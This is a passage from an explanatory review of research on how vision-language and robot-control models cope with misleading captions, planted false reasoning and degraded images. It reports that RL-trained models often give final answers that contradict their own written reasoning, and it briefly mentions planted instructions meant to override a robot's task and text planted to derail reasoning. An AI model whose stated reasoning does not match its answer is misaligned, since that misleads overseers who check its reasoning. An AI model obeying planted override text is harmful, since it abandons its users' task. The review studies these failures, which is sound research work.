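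Models that reason aren't always more distractible. With distractions added, GPT-5, which reasons before answering, fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, while the older GPT-4o fell from 76.7% to 69.2%, so GPT-5's lead grew from 4.9 points to 8.9. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, but the result suggests that the weakness comes from particular training methods. The distractions are also harsher than ordinary clutter, since GPT-5.5 was asked for marks that would lead to a specific wrong answer.

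### Text that contradicts the picture

Unlike a typing error, a false caption gives the model an answer that competes with the one in the picture. For example, a photograph of a departure board might show platform 4 above the caption "The 9:40 is leaving from platform 6". A model that replies "6" may have read the board correctly but followed the caption. In real use, that answer might even be right, if the platform changed after the traveller took the photograph. Tests with false captions therefore measure which source a model follows, whereas typos test whether it can still interpret the question.

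*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicts between text and image to test five models that developers trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The main tests use simple spatial questions, such as which side of an object faces the camera. The researchers either put a misleading caption before the question or wrote the first lines of the model's reasoning, including a false statement about the picture.

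On clean inputs, the five trained models beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B in only eight of 25 comparisons across five test sets, so they had little gain to lose when inputs were altered. On questions that require several steps, all five did worse than the original, by 2.9 to 11.0 points. The models' developers had reported gains on other benchmarks, so part of the problem is that those gains did not carry over to basic spatial questions.

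Misleading captions and planted false reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. The false reasoning pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero for VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Adding "but I think" after the false reasoning, or "but I could be wrong" after the caption, restored much of the lost accuracy. The models could therefore still answer from the picture.

Having to choose an option does not fully explain the models' failures. When Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" to the choices, the models chose it in only 0.3% to 12% of cases on average, depending on the model and the text, and accuracy usually fell slightly.

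Four proprietary models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on every dataset. They often detected the conflict between image and text but didn't always resolve it well. One reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to match a false caption.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcomings in how developers of open models use reinforcement learning. That is possible, but the proprietary models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training. The test with planted reasoning was also easier for the proprietary models in one respect, because outsiders cannot write the start of these models' reasoning directly and the researchers had to ask for it in the prompt. The researchers also left out replies that contained no answer.

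### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Some open models stayed accurate despite the planted reasoning, but not because they corrected it. Zhao and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, compare the conclusion of each model's written reasoning with its final answer. Many correct answers followed reasoning that ended in a different answer. The models that best resisted the false text also had the most mismatches between reasoning and final answer, even on unaltered questions.

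Suppose the planted text gives platform 6 for the 9:40 train, and the model's reasoning ends with "platform 6", but its final answer is "4", which is correct. The response would get full marks for accuracy, but someone who checked the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would be misled.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to see how this inconsistency develops. They used about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. Accuracy rose during training, even with misleading text. But the share of replies whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer generally fell behind accuracy, and often declined.

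The reward depends only on the answer and its format, so the written reasoning can drift as long as the answer stays right. Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between different training data mixtures. The general drift is therefore better supported than any ranking of the mixtures.

In a separate analysis, a model's confidence on the original question helped predict which answers would survive misleading text, but much more so for SpaceR, one of the five models, than for Vision-R1. When one of SpaceR's answers survived planted reasoning and another didn't, the model had given the correct option a higher probability on the surviving question 94.5% of the time. For Vision-R1 the figure was 64%, and chance is 50%.

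Zhao and colleagues suggest using confidence to filter out likely errors, but users can't calculate the probability of the correct option without already knowing which option is correct. They can calculate the spread of probability over all the options without an answer key, but its accuracy at identifying the answer that survived planted reasoning was only 61% to 81%.

### Rewarding a second look at the picture

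If reinforcement learning lets reasoning drift away from the picture, a change to the reward signal might help. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every token in a reply the same credit for the final result. It instead gives more credit to steps that come before the model looks back at the picture.

The program first measures how much attention each new token pays to the image and compares it with the average for the previous 16 tokens. A sudden rise counts as a second look, which it converts into a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It then passes the final reward backwards through the reply, multiplying it at each token by

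$$\gamma_t = \gamma_{\text{base}} + b\,(\gamma_{\text{max}} - \gamma_{\text{base}})\,r_t,$$

where $b$ sets how much the second looks count. With values of 0.9 for an ordinary token and 0.99 for a clear second look, a step ten ordinary tokens before the end receives $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the reward. If five of those ten tokens are second looks, it receives 56%. The training data contained no deliberately corrupted pictures.

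The researchers tested the result on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about misleading or edited images. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the strongest setting of each perturbation.

| Picture | GRPO | RECAP | Lead of RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8% | 66.6% | 3.8 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 53.4% | 58.5% | 5.1 |
| JPEG quality 10 | 53.9% | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches replaced with grey | 52.1% | 59.0% | 6.9 |
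| Unrelated icon in a corner | 58.9% | 63.2% | 4.3 |

RECAP kept its lead over GRPO in all four cases and extended it in three. With grey patches, RECAP retained 89% of its accuracy and GRPO 83%. By these figures RECAP's advantage is largest with grey patches, although the paper's text calls this its hardest case and says the advantage narrows slightly. Rephrasing the questions barely changed RECAP's lead, which was still 3.8 points. RECAP's accuracy also varied less across wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.8 for GRPO.

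Guessing gets about 50% of these questions right. With noise or grey patches, GRPO scores only 2 to 3 points above that, although it retains over 80% of its accuracy by the usual calculation. RECAP stays 7 to 9 points above guessing in all three of the harsher tests, so its advantage over GRPO looks larger by this measure.

The reported results don't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning helps on damaged images. GRPO raised the model's clean score by 2.7 points, but the table of perturbed results doesn't include the model before GRPO training.

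### Which gains survive, and in which sense?

Models that do better on clean inputs usually still do better under ordinary corruption. This holds for most of the comparisons between larger and smaller models, between Gemini and open models, and between answers with and without a crop. The lead usually shrinks, and it can disappear when the gain depends on fine detail, as it did for the thinking model on charts.

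Gains in retention are much rarer. Neither more parameters nor training for reasoning improved it consistently, and the crop lowered it on average. RECAP provides the best evidence that a training method can improve both accuracy and retention, but that evidence comes from one benchmark.

Effective robustness has mostly not been measured for multimodal models, because measuring it requires running the same tests on many models. The estimates for different model sizes are all within a point of zero. The only clear candidate for a real advantage is Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus under heavy noise, and nobody has yet repeated that result on new questions.

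A reasoning model's lead over its base model is unreliable when the input contains misleading marks. Three reasoning models that beat their base models on clean pictures did worse than them on Distract-Bench. Scores on blurred pictures give little indication of whether a reasoning model is an improvement for users who paste in captions, notes or search results, so a developer would have to test it with that kind of text.

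## Can models be trained to cope with degraded inputs, or to notice them?

Larger models and reinforcement learning aimed at general reasoning rarely help models retain accuracy on damaged inputs, so some researchers train models specifically to handle them. The results are easy to overrate. A model trained on motion blur may improve only on motion blur, and training can raise accuracy on sharp and blurred pictures alike without making the model more resistant to damage. To judge a remedy, we need to know which corruptions were used in training, whether the model kept its accuracy on clean inputs, and whether the benefit lasts at the most severe level of corruption.

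### Naming the damage before answering

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe how an image is degraded before answering. For the blurred departure board, the reply would name motion blur, rate its strength from 0 to 1, and describe what it affects. It would then reason about the scene as if the picture were clean and give the platform.

The training set has 10,000 questions about photographs. A program damaged each photograph at random strengths, using 16 types of degradation that include lens blur, compression, darkness, noise and graffiti. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The model learned to imitate a quarter of these examples, then went through reinforcement learning on the rest. One reward favours replies of a suitable length, which is longer for worse damage. The other compares the damage the model names with the real damage:

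$$r_{\text{deg}} = \sum_i \sum_j \left[\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i = \tau^*_j\}\left(1 - |s_i - s^*_j|\right) - \mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \neq \tau^*_j\}\right],$$

where $\tau_i$ and $s_i$ are a type and strength that the model names, and $\tau^*_j$ and $s^*_j$ are the real ones. If the only damage is motion blur of strength 0.8 and the model says motion blur of 0.6, it earns 0.8. If it says noise, it loses 1.

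As printed, the formula doesn't work for images with several kinds of damage, because it compares every named type with every real one. For an image with three types, naming all of them correctly scores −3 (3 points for the matches minus 6 for the mismatched pairs), while naming nothing scores 0. The released code may pair the types properly. Neither reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

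The table shows accuracy on three general benchmarks, with random damage at a quarter, half and all of full strength.

| Benchmark and model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% | Points lost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.6% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 74.5% | 6.1 |
| MMMB, Robust-R1 | 81.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 6.1 |
| MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 52.9% | 51.9% | 48.7% | 6.1 |
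| MMStar, Robust-R1 | 56.9% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 63.4% | 60.7% | 4.6 |
| RealWorldQA, Robust-R1 | 67.7% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 63.3% | 4.5 |

Robust-R1 scores higher than its base model in every column, so it kept its accuracy on clean images and was still ahead at full corruption strength. Tang and colleagues also claim a "markedly smaller performance drop compared to all baselines", but the drop is about the same as the base model's on two benchmarks and larger on MMStar. Another baseline, Gemma3-4B, lost only 1.9 points on MMMB, although it started from 71.0%.

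Robust-R1 was also tested on R-Bench, a benchmark of images with realistic damage at three levels. On the multiple-choice questions, it beat its base model by 1.2 points at the low level and 3.7 points at both the middle and high levels. The scores are consistent with sets of 160 to 170 questions, so a lead of 3.7 points would be about six questions and could be due to chance.

The best evidence that the diagnosis helps comes from removing parts of the training. Without the written reasoning, accuracy on the most damaged multiple-choice images was 47.6%, below the untrained base model's 57.3%. Accuracy was 55% with the reasoning but without the reward for naming damage, and 61.0% with both. But on the three general benchmarks at full strength, the whole reinforcement learning stage changed accuracy by only −0.7 to +0.4 points.

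The method makes every reply longer because the model has to write the diagnosis first. The paper doesn't report the training time or the delay per answer.

### Restoring the picture

Describing an image's corruption in words can't recover a missing digit. In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to generate a restored version of the image, then answer using both the corrupted and restored versions. They started from BAGEL, which can both generate images and answer questions about them.

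Training has three stages. The model first learns restoration from 750,000 pairs of damaged and clean images from ImageNet-C. Reinforcement learning then rewards restored pictures that resemble the clean ones, both in pixel structure, measured by SSIM, and in content. The content reward is

$$e^{-5(1 - c)},$$

where $c$ is the similarity between the two pictures' features in a small version of CLIP. A similarity of 1 earns the full reward, and 0.9 earns 0.61. In the third stage, the model learns to answer from both pictures, using the Robust-R1 data.

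| Benchmark and model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% | Points lost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB, BAGEL | 81.9% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 78.5% | 3.4 |
| MMMB, Robust-U1 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 83.2% | 1.6 |
| MMStar, BAGEL | 66.1% | 64.7% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 6.5 |
| MMStar, Robust-U1 | 67.2% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 63.9% | 3.3 |
| RealWorldQA, BAGEL | 68.8% | 65.8% | 67.8% | 63.1% | 5.6 |
| RealWorldQA, Robust-U1 | 72.8% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 5.4 |

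Robust-U1 improves accuracy on clean images and, on two of the three benchmarks, roughly halves the drop in accuracy caused by corruption. On R-Bench's multiple-choice questions, its lead over BAGEL grows from 1.8 points at the low corruption level to 7.5 and 9.8 at the higher ones. A method that counteracts corruption should help most when the corruption is worst, as it does here.

The headline rise in the overall R-Bench score, from 57.7% to 74.0%, is less informative. About 70% of it comes from image captions, where Robust-U1 leads by 36 points even on lightly damaged pictures. GPT-3.5-turbo graded the captions against reference texts, so part of the lead may reflect a change in how the model writes captions. With GPT-4o as the grader, Robust-U1's caption score at the high level falls from 76.4% to 64.4%. Tang and colleagues did not regrade BAGEL's captions with GPT-4o.

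Restoration seems to help beyond what the extra reasoning data contributes. Training on reasoning alone raised the overall score to 62.0%, and training on restoration alone raised it to 66.2%.

Restoration by a separate program worked much worse. The researchers used four existing programs to restore images before passing them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the best combination scored 55.1%. The paper also reports a score of 62.0% for a standard model with no restoration. If that model is also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as its description suggests, restoring the images lowered its score.

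A restored picture can also be sharp but wrong. The paper gives the example of an unreadable number plate that becomes a clear but invented number. When Robust-U1 answered from the restored picture alone, 4.1% of its answers were wrong where the clean picture had led to a correct one, compared with 15.6% for untrained BAGEL. The test doesn't measure how often restoration spoils an answer that the model would have got right from the damaged picture.

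Restoration also takes a lot of computing time. Training took 2,144 GPU-hours, and each answer took 55.0 seconds, compared with 1.8 for the standard model. Restoring pictures that were already clean did not lower accuracy (78.2% before and 78.7% after), but it still takes the extra time.

### Adding noise inside the model

Parikh and colleagues avoid any delay for the user by changing only the training. Their method, latent denoising, disturbs some image tokens after the projector and makes the language model recover the originals. In the LLaVA version with 576 image tokens, it adds noise to 57 and replaces another 11 with a blank marker. A noisy token is

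$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \tau)z + \tau\epsilon,$$

where $z$ is the original token, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. The method mostly adds noise to tokens from important parts of the picture and blanks out less important ones, so that the task stays solvable.

During training, a small extra network predicts the image encoder's clean features from the values at a middle layer of the language model, and its errors count towards the training loss. The researchers then remove the extra network and stop adding noise, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

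They compared each model with one trained on the same data without denoising. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on blurred images, at severity levels 3 and 5 on ImageNet-C's scale.

| Benchmark | Without denoising: clean, level 3, level 5 | With denoising: clean, level 3, level 5 | Lead: clean, level 3, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 60.2%, 54.5%, 51.1% | 64.6%, 61.0%, 57.9% | 4.4, 6.5, 6.8 |
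| MMBench | 83.1%, 68.3%, 60.2% | 84.5%, 70.6%, 62.5% | 1.4, 2.3, 2.3 |
| MMStar | 61.3%, 51.0%, 42.0% | 62.5%, 52.4%, 42.7% | 1.2, 1.4, 0.7 |
| TextVQA | 81.8%, 48.5%, 33.9% | 83.7%, 50.1%, 35.9% | 1.9, 1.6, 2.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.0%, 48.5%, 22.7% | 85.4%, 50.3%, 24.6% | 2.4, 1.8, 1.9 |

Training perturbed tokens rather than pixels, so none of the test corruptions appeared in it. For Qwen, accuracy on clean inputs improved on 17 of 18 benchmarks, and the trained model kept its lead up to severity level 5 under noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

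The method gives little protection against the damage itself. Averaged over the ten benchmarks scored in percentages, level-5 blur lowers the comparison model's score by 26.7 points and the denoised model's by 25.8, a difference of about one point. Most of the denoised model's lead is already there on clean pictures. The benefit is largest on GQA, which tests questions about objects and their positions. On TextVQA, where the model has to read, accuracy still falls by more than half, as we would expect if blur has erased the letters.

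### Putting the picture's content into the text

Ryan and colleagues change the training data instead. They divide the information that an image $X_V$ and a text $X_T$ give about an answer $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S.$$

$R$ is information in both the image and the text, $U_V$ is information only in the image, $U_T$ is information only in the text, and $S$ is information that appears only when they are combined. Adding a caption to the text turns some of $U_V$ into $R$. Training on such examples is meant to teach a model to use both inputs and to rely on one when the other is damaged.

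Captions can also backfire. When the researchers captioned videos in a humour dataset where most of the information was in $S$, the captions increased $U_T$ and left $R$ at zero. Their full method therefore estimates the four parts for each example and captions only the examples where $U_V$ is largest. The estimates work only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, so for general training the researchers captioned 25% or 50% of about 984,000 examples without them. The results below therefore cover the added captions but not the selection method.

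The table gives accuracy on GQA for two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, calculated from the relative changes in the paper. The image damage is random noise, and the text damage consists of inserted, deleted or replaced characters.

| Model and share captioned | Clean | Image, level 3 | Image, level 5 | Text, level 1 | Text, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.1% | 25.0% | 8.5% |
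| 4B, 25% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 18.6% | 3.9% |
| 4B, 50% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| 8B, none | 37.2% | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.6% | 8.2% |
| 8B, 25% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 28.2% | 6.7% |
| 8B, 50% | 38.3% | 37.3% | 36.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% |

The 4B model with 25% of its examples captioned has the best stability score because its accuracy rises by 9.2% of its clean value under the harshest noise. It is still less accurate under that noise than the model without captions. Captioning 50% of the examples raises accuracy by 1 to 3 points on both clean and noisy images, with no clear change in retention.

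Captions did little to help with damaged text. Even at level 1, the models lost about a quarter of their accuracy, and captioning 50% of the examples barely changed that. Low scores are expected at level 5, where the edits can make a question unreadable.

Scores on clean inputs from other benchmarks were erratic. On TextVQA, the 8B model scored 43.0% without captions, 27.2% with 25% captioned and 42.6% with 50%. On MathVista, it rose from 16.7% to 32.7% and then 35.0%. Swings this large suggest that something besides the captions, such as the format of the answers, affected the scores. Training the 8B model took about 16 GPU-hours, not including the compute a 32-billion-parameter model used to write the captions.

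Training also can't make this approach work when the answer appears only in the unreadable input. If the board is unreadable, the model can't get the platform number from the traveller's question, because the question doesn't contain it.

### Training on damaged images and instructions

The best evidence on damage to both image and text at once comes from robot control. *STRONG-VLA* trains models that take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements instead of text. Their score is the share of tasks they complete.

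The method first trains a model on altered instructions, then on damaged images, with the strength rising in steps. A second stage uses only clean data. The reasoning is that damaged inputs teach a model to ignore fine detail that clean inputs require it to notice, so mixing the two could make the training conflict.

The next table shows the average of the reported success rates for three models before and after this training. "Held out" means that the kind of damage did not appear in training.

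| Input | OpenVLA: before, after | OpenVLA-OFT: before, after | π0: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3%, 69.3% | 96.5%, 95.8% | 89.8%, 92.5% |
| Altered text, used in training | 47.1%, 68.1% | 52.9%, 89.4% | 55.1%, 89.0% |
| Altered text, held out | 44.9%, 55.8% | 55.8%, 82.2% | 51.4%, 61.5% |
| Damaged image, used in training | 47.0%, 51.3% | 92.8%, 95.0% | 84.7%, 91.0% |
| Damaged image, held out | 68.6%, 68.6% | 95.6%, 95.0% | 91.4%, 92.0% |
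| Both altered | 23.9%, 47.2% | 59.2%, 82.1% | 45.3%, 88.2% |

Performance on clean inputs stayed within a point for two models and improved for the third. The gains on altered text are large, and some carry over to new kinds of text, such as irrelevant descriptions of the surroundings. But the training text includes planted instructions meant to override the task, which go beyond ordinary noise. Most of OpenVLA-OFT's gain comes from resisting these instructions. Its success rate with nonsense characters rose only from 91.4% to 95.9%.

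The joint tests add nonsense or a planted instruction to the end of the text and also change the picture's colours or cover part of it. Training included each of these changes, though each joint test combines two of them. Most of the benefit comes from coping better with the altered text. For π0, training raised success by 49.75 points when only nonsense was added and by 48.75 points when the colours changed too.

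Training on damaged inputs matters more than separating the two stages. OpenVLA trained on a mix of clean and damaged data in a single stage reached 65.6% on the altered text used in training and 51.1% on the damaged images, compared with 68.1% and 51.3% for the two-stage version.

### Does the benefit carry over to new damage?

The flat results on held-out images in *STRONG-VLA* can't establish a failure to generalise, though the paper interprets them that way. The test used four kinds of noise that lowered the untrained models' success by less than 2 points, so training had almost no loss to recover. Even a gain would have been weak evidence of transfer, because the four kinds have the same names as noise types used in training and differ mainly in varying over time.

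A separate comparison in *STRONG-VLA* tests models on Gaussian noise stronger than the noise its method used in training. OpenVLA completed 0.8% of tasks before the training and 1.0% after it, while RobustVLA, a rival method that trains with stronger noise, reached 60.9%. π0 improved from 51.4% to 81.3% with the STRONG-VLA training, but it had already handled the noise much better than OpenVLA. Training on a corruption may therefore not help once the corruption gets much stronger.

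Neither Robust-R1 nor Robust-U1 reports a test on types of damage held out of training. Robust-U1's examples from R-Bench show motion blur, compression and poor light, all of which also occur in its training data. Its training also included ImageNet-C's corruptions, which the benchmark's creators had reserved for testing. Robust-U1's gains may well extend to new types of damage, but the published results can't show whether they come from a general skill or from practice on similar images.

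The image remedy that improved retention the most was also trained the most on damage similar to the test's. Latent denoising, which used no damaged images in training, improved retention only slightly. The methods also differ in base model and compute, so overlap between training and test damage is only one possible explanation. One could check this directly by training Robust-U1 without any blurred images, including those in ImageNet-C, and then testing it on blurred images.

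### Can a model tell that its input is bad?

Robust-R1 depends on recognising damage, which models don't always do well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger relative of Robust-R1's base model, detected compression only when it was close to the maximum. Tang and colleagues report that the reward for naming damage reduced Robust-R1's errors in identifying both its type and its strength. They call their test set out-of-domain, but the same program seems to have damaged both the test and training images. The model has no correct name to give for a corruption outside the 16 types.

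A wrong diagnosis matters less if the system uses it only to decide whether to restore the picture. Tang and colleagues tested a version of Robust-U1 that restores a picture only when it detects damage. It scored 70.8% on R-Bench, compared with 74.0% when every picture was restored, and the average time per answer fell from 55.0 to 24.6 seconds. Judging by these times, it seems to have restored roughly half the pictures, although all of them were damaged. Some of the rest were probably clear enough to answer from without restoration. This version should save more time on everyday photographs, since most of them need no restoration.

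Noticing damage also doesn't guarantee that a model will be cautious. In one R-Bench example, Robust-R1 has to say which way a vehicle is travelling. It reports compression with a strength of 0.44 and darkness with a strength of 0.6, and writes that the vehicle's direction "is not immediately clear". It then answers "straight", but the vehicle is going left.

The training data could teach the model to describe severe damage and still give a definite answer when the evidence is gone. GPT-4o was given the correct answer for each image and asked to write reasoning and a conclusion that led to it. The strength of the damage was random, so some images may no longer have shown the evidence for that answer.

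A system could use the named strength as a signal to decline, but it would be a crude one, because the harm depends on the question as well as the picture. Training could instead reward good decisions about when to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

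With $k = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Robust-R1's rewards cover the diagnosis and the length of the reply, but include nothing like this rule. A model trained with this rule would also need testing on clean pictures, because a model that declines too readily, as one did in Hao and Floresca's experiment, is no use either.
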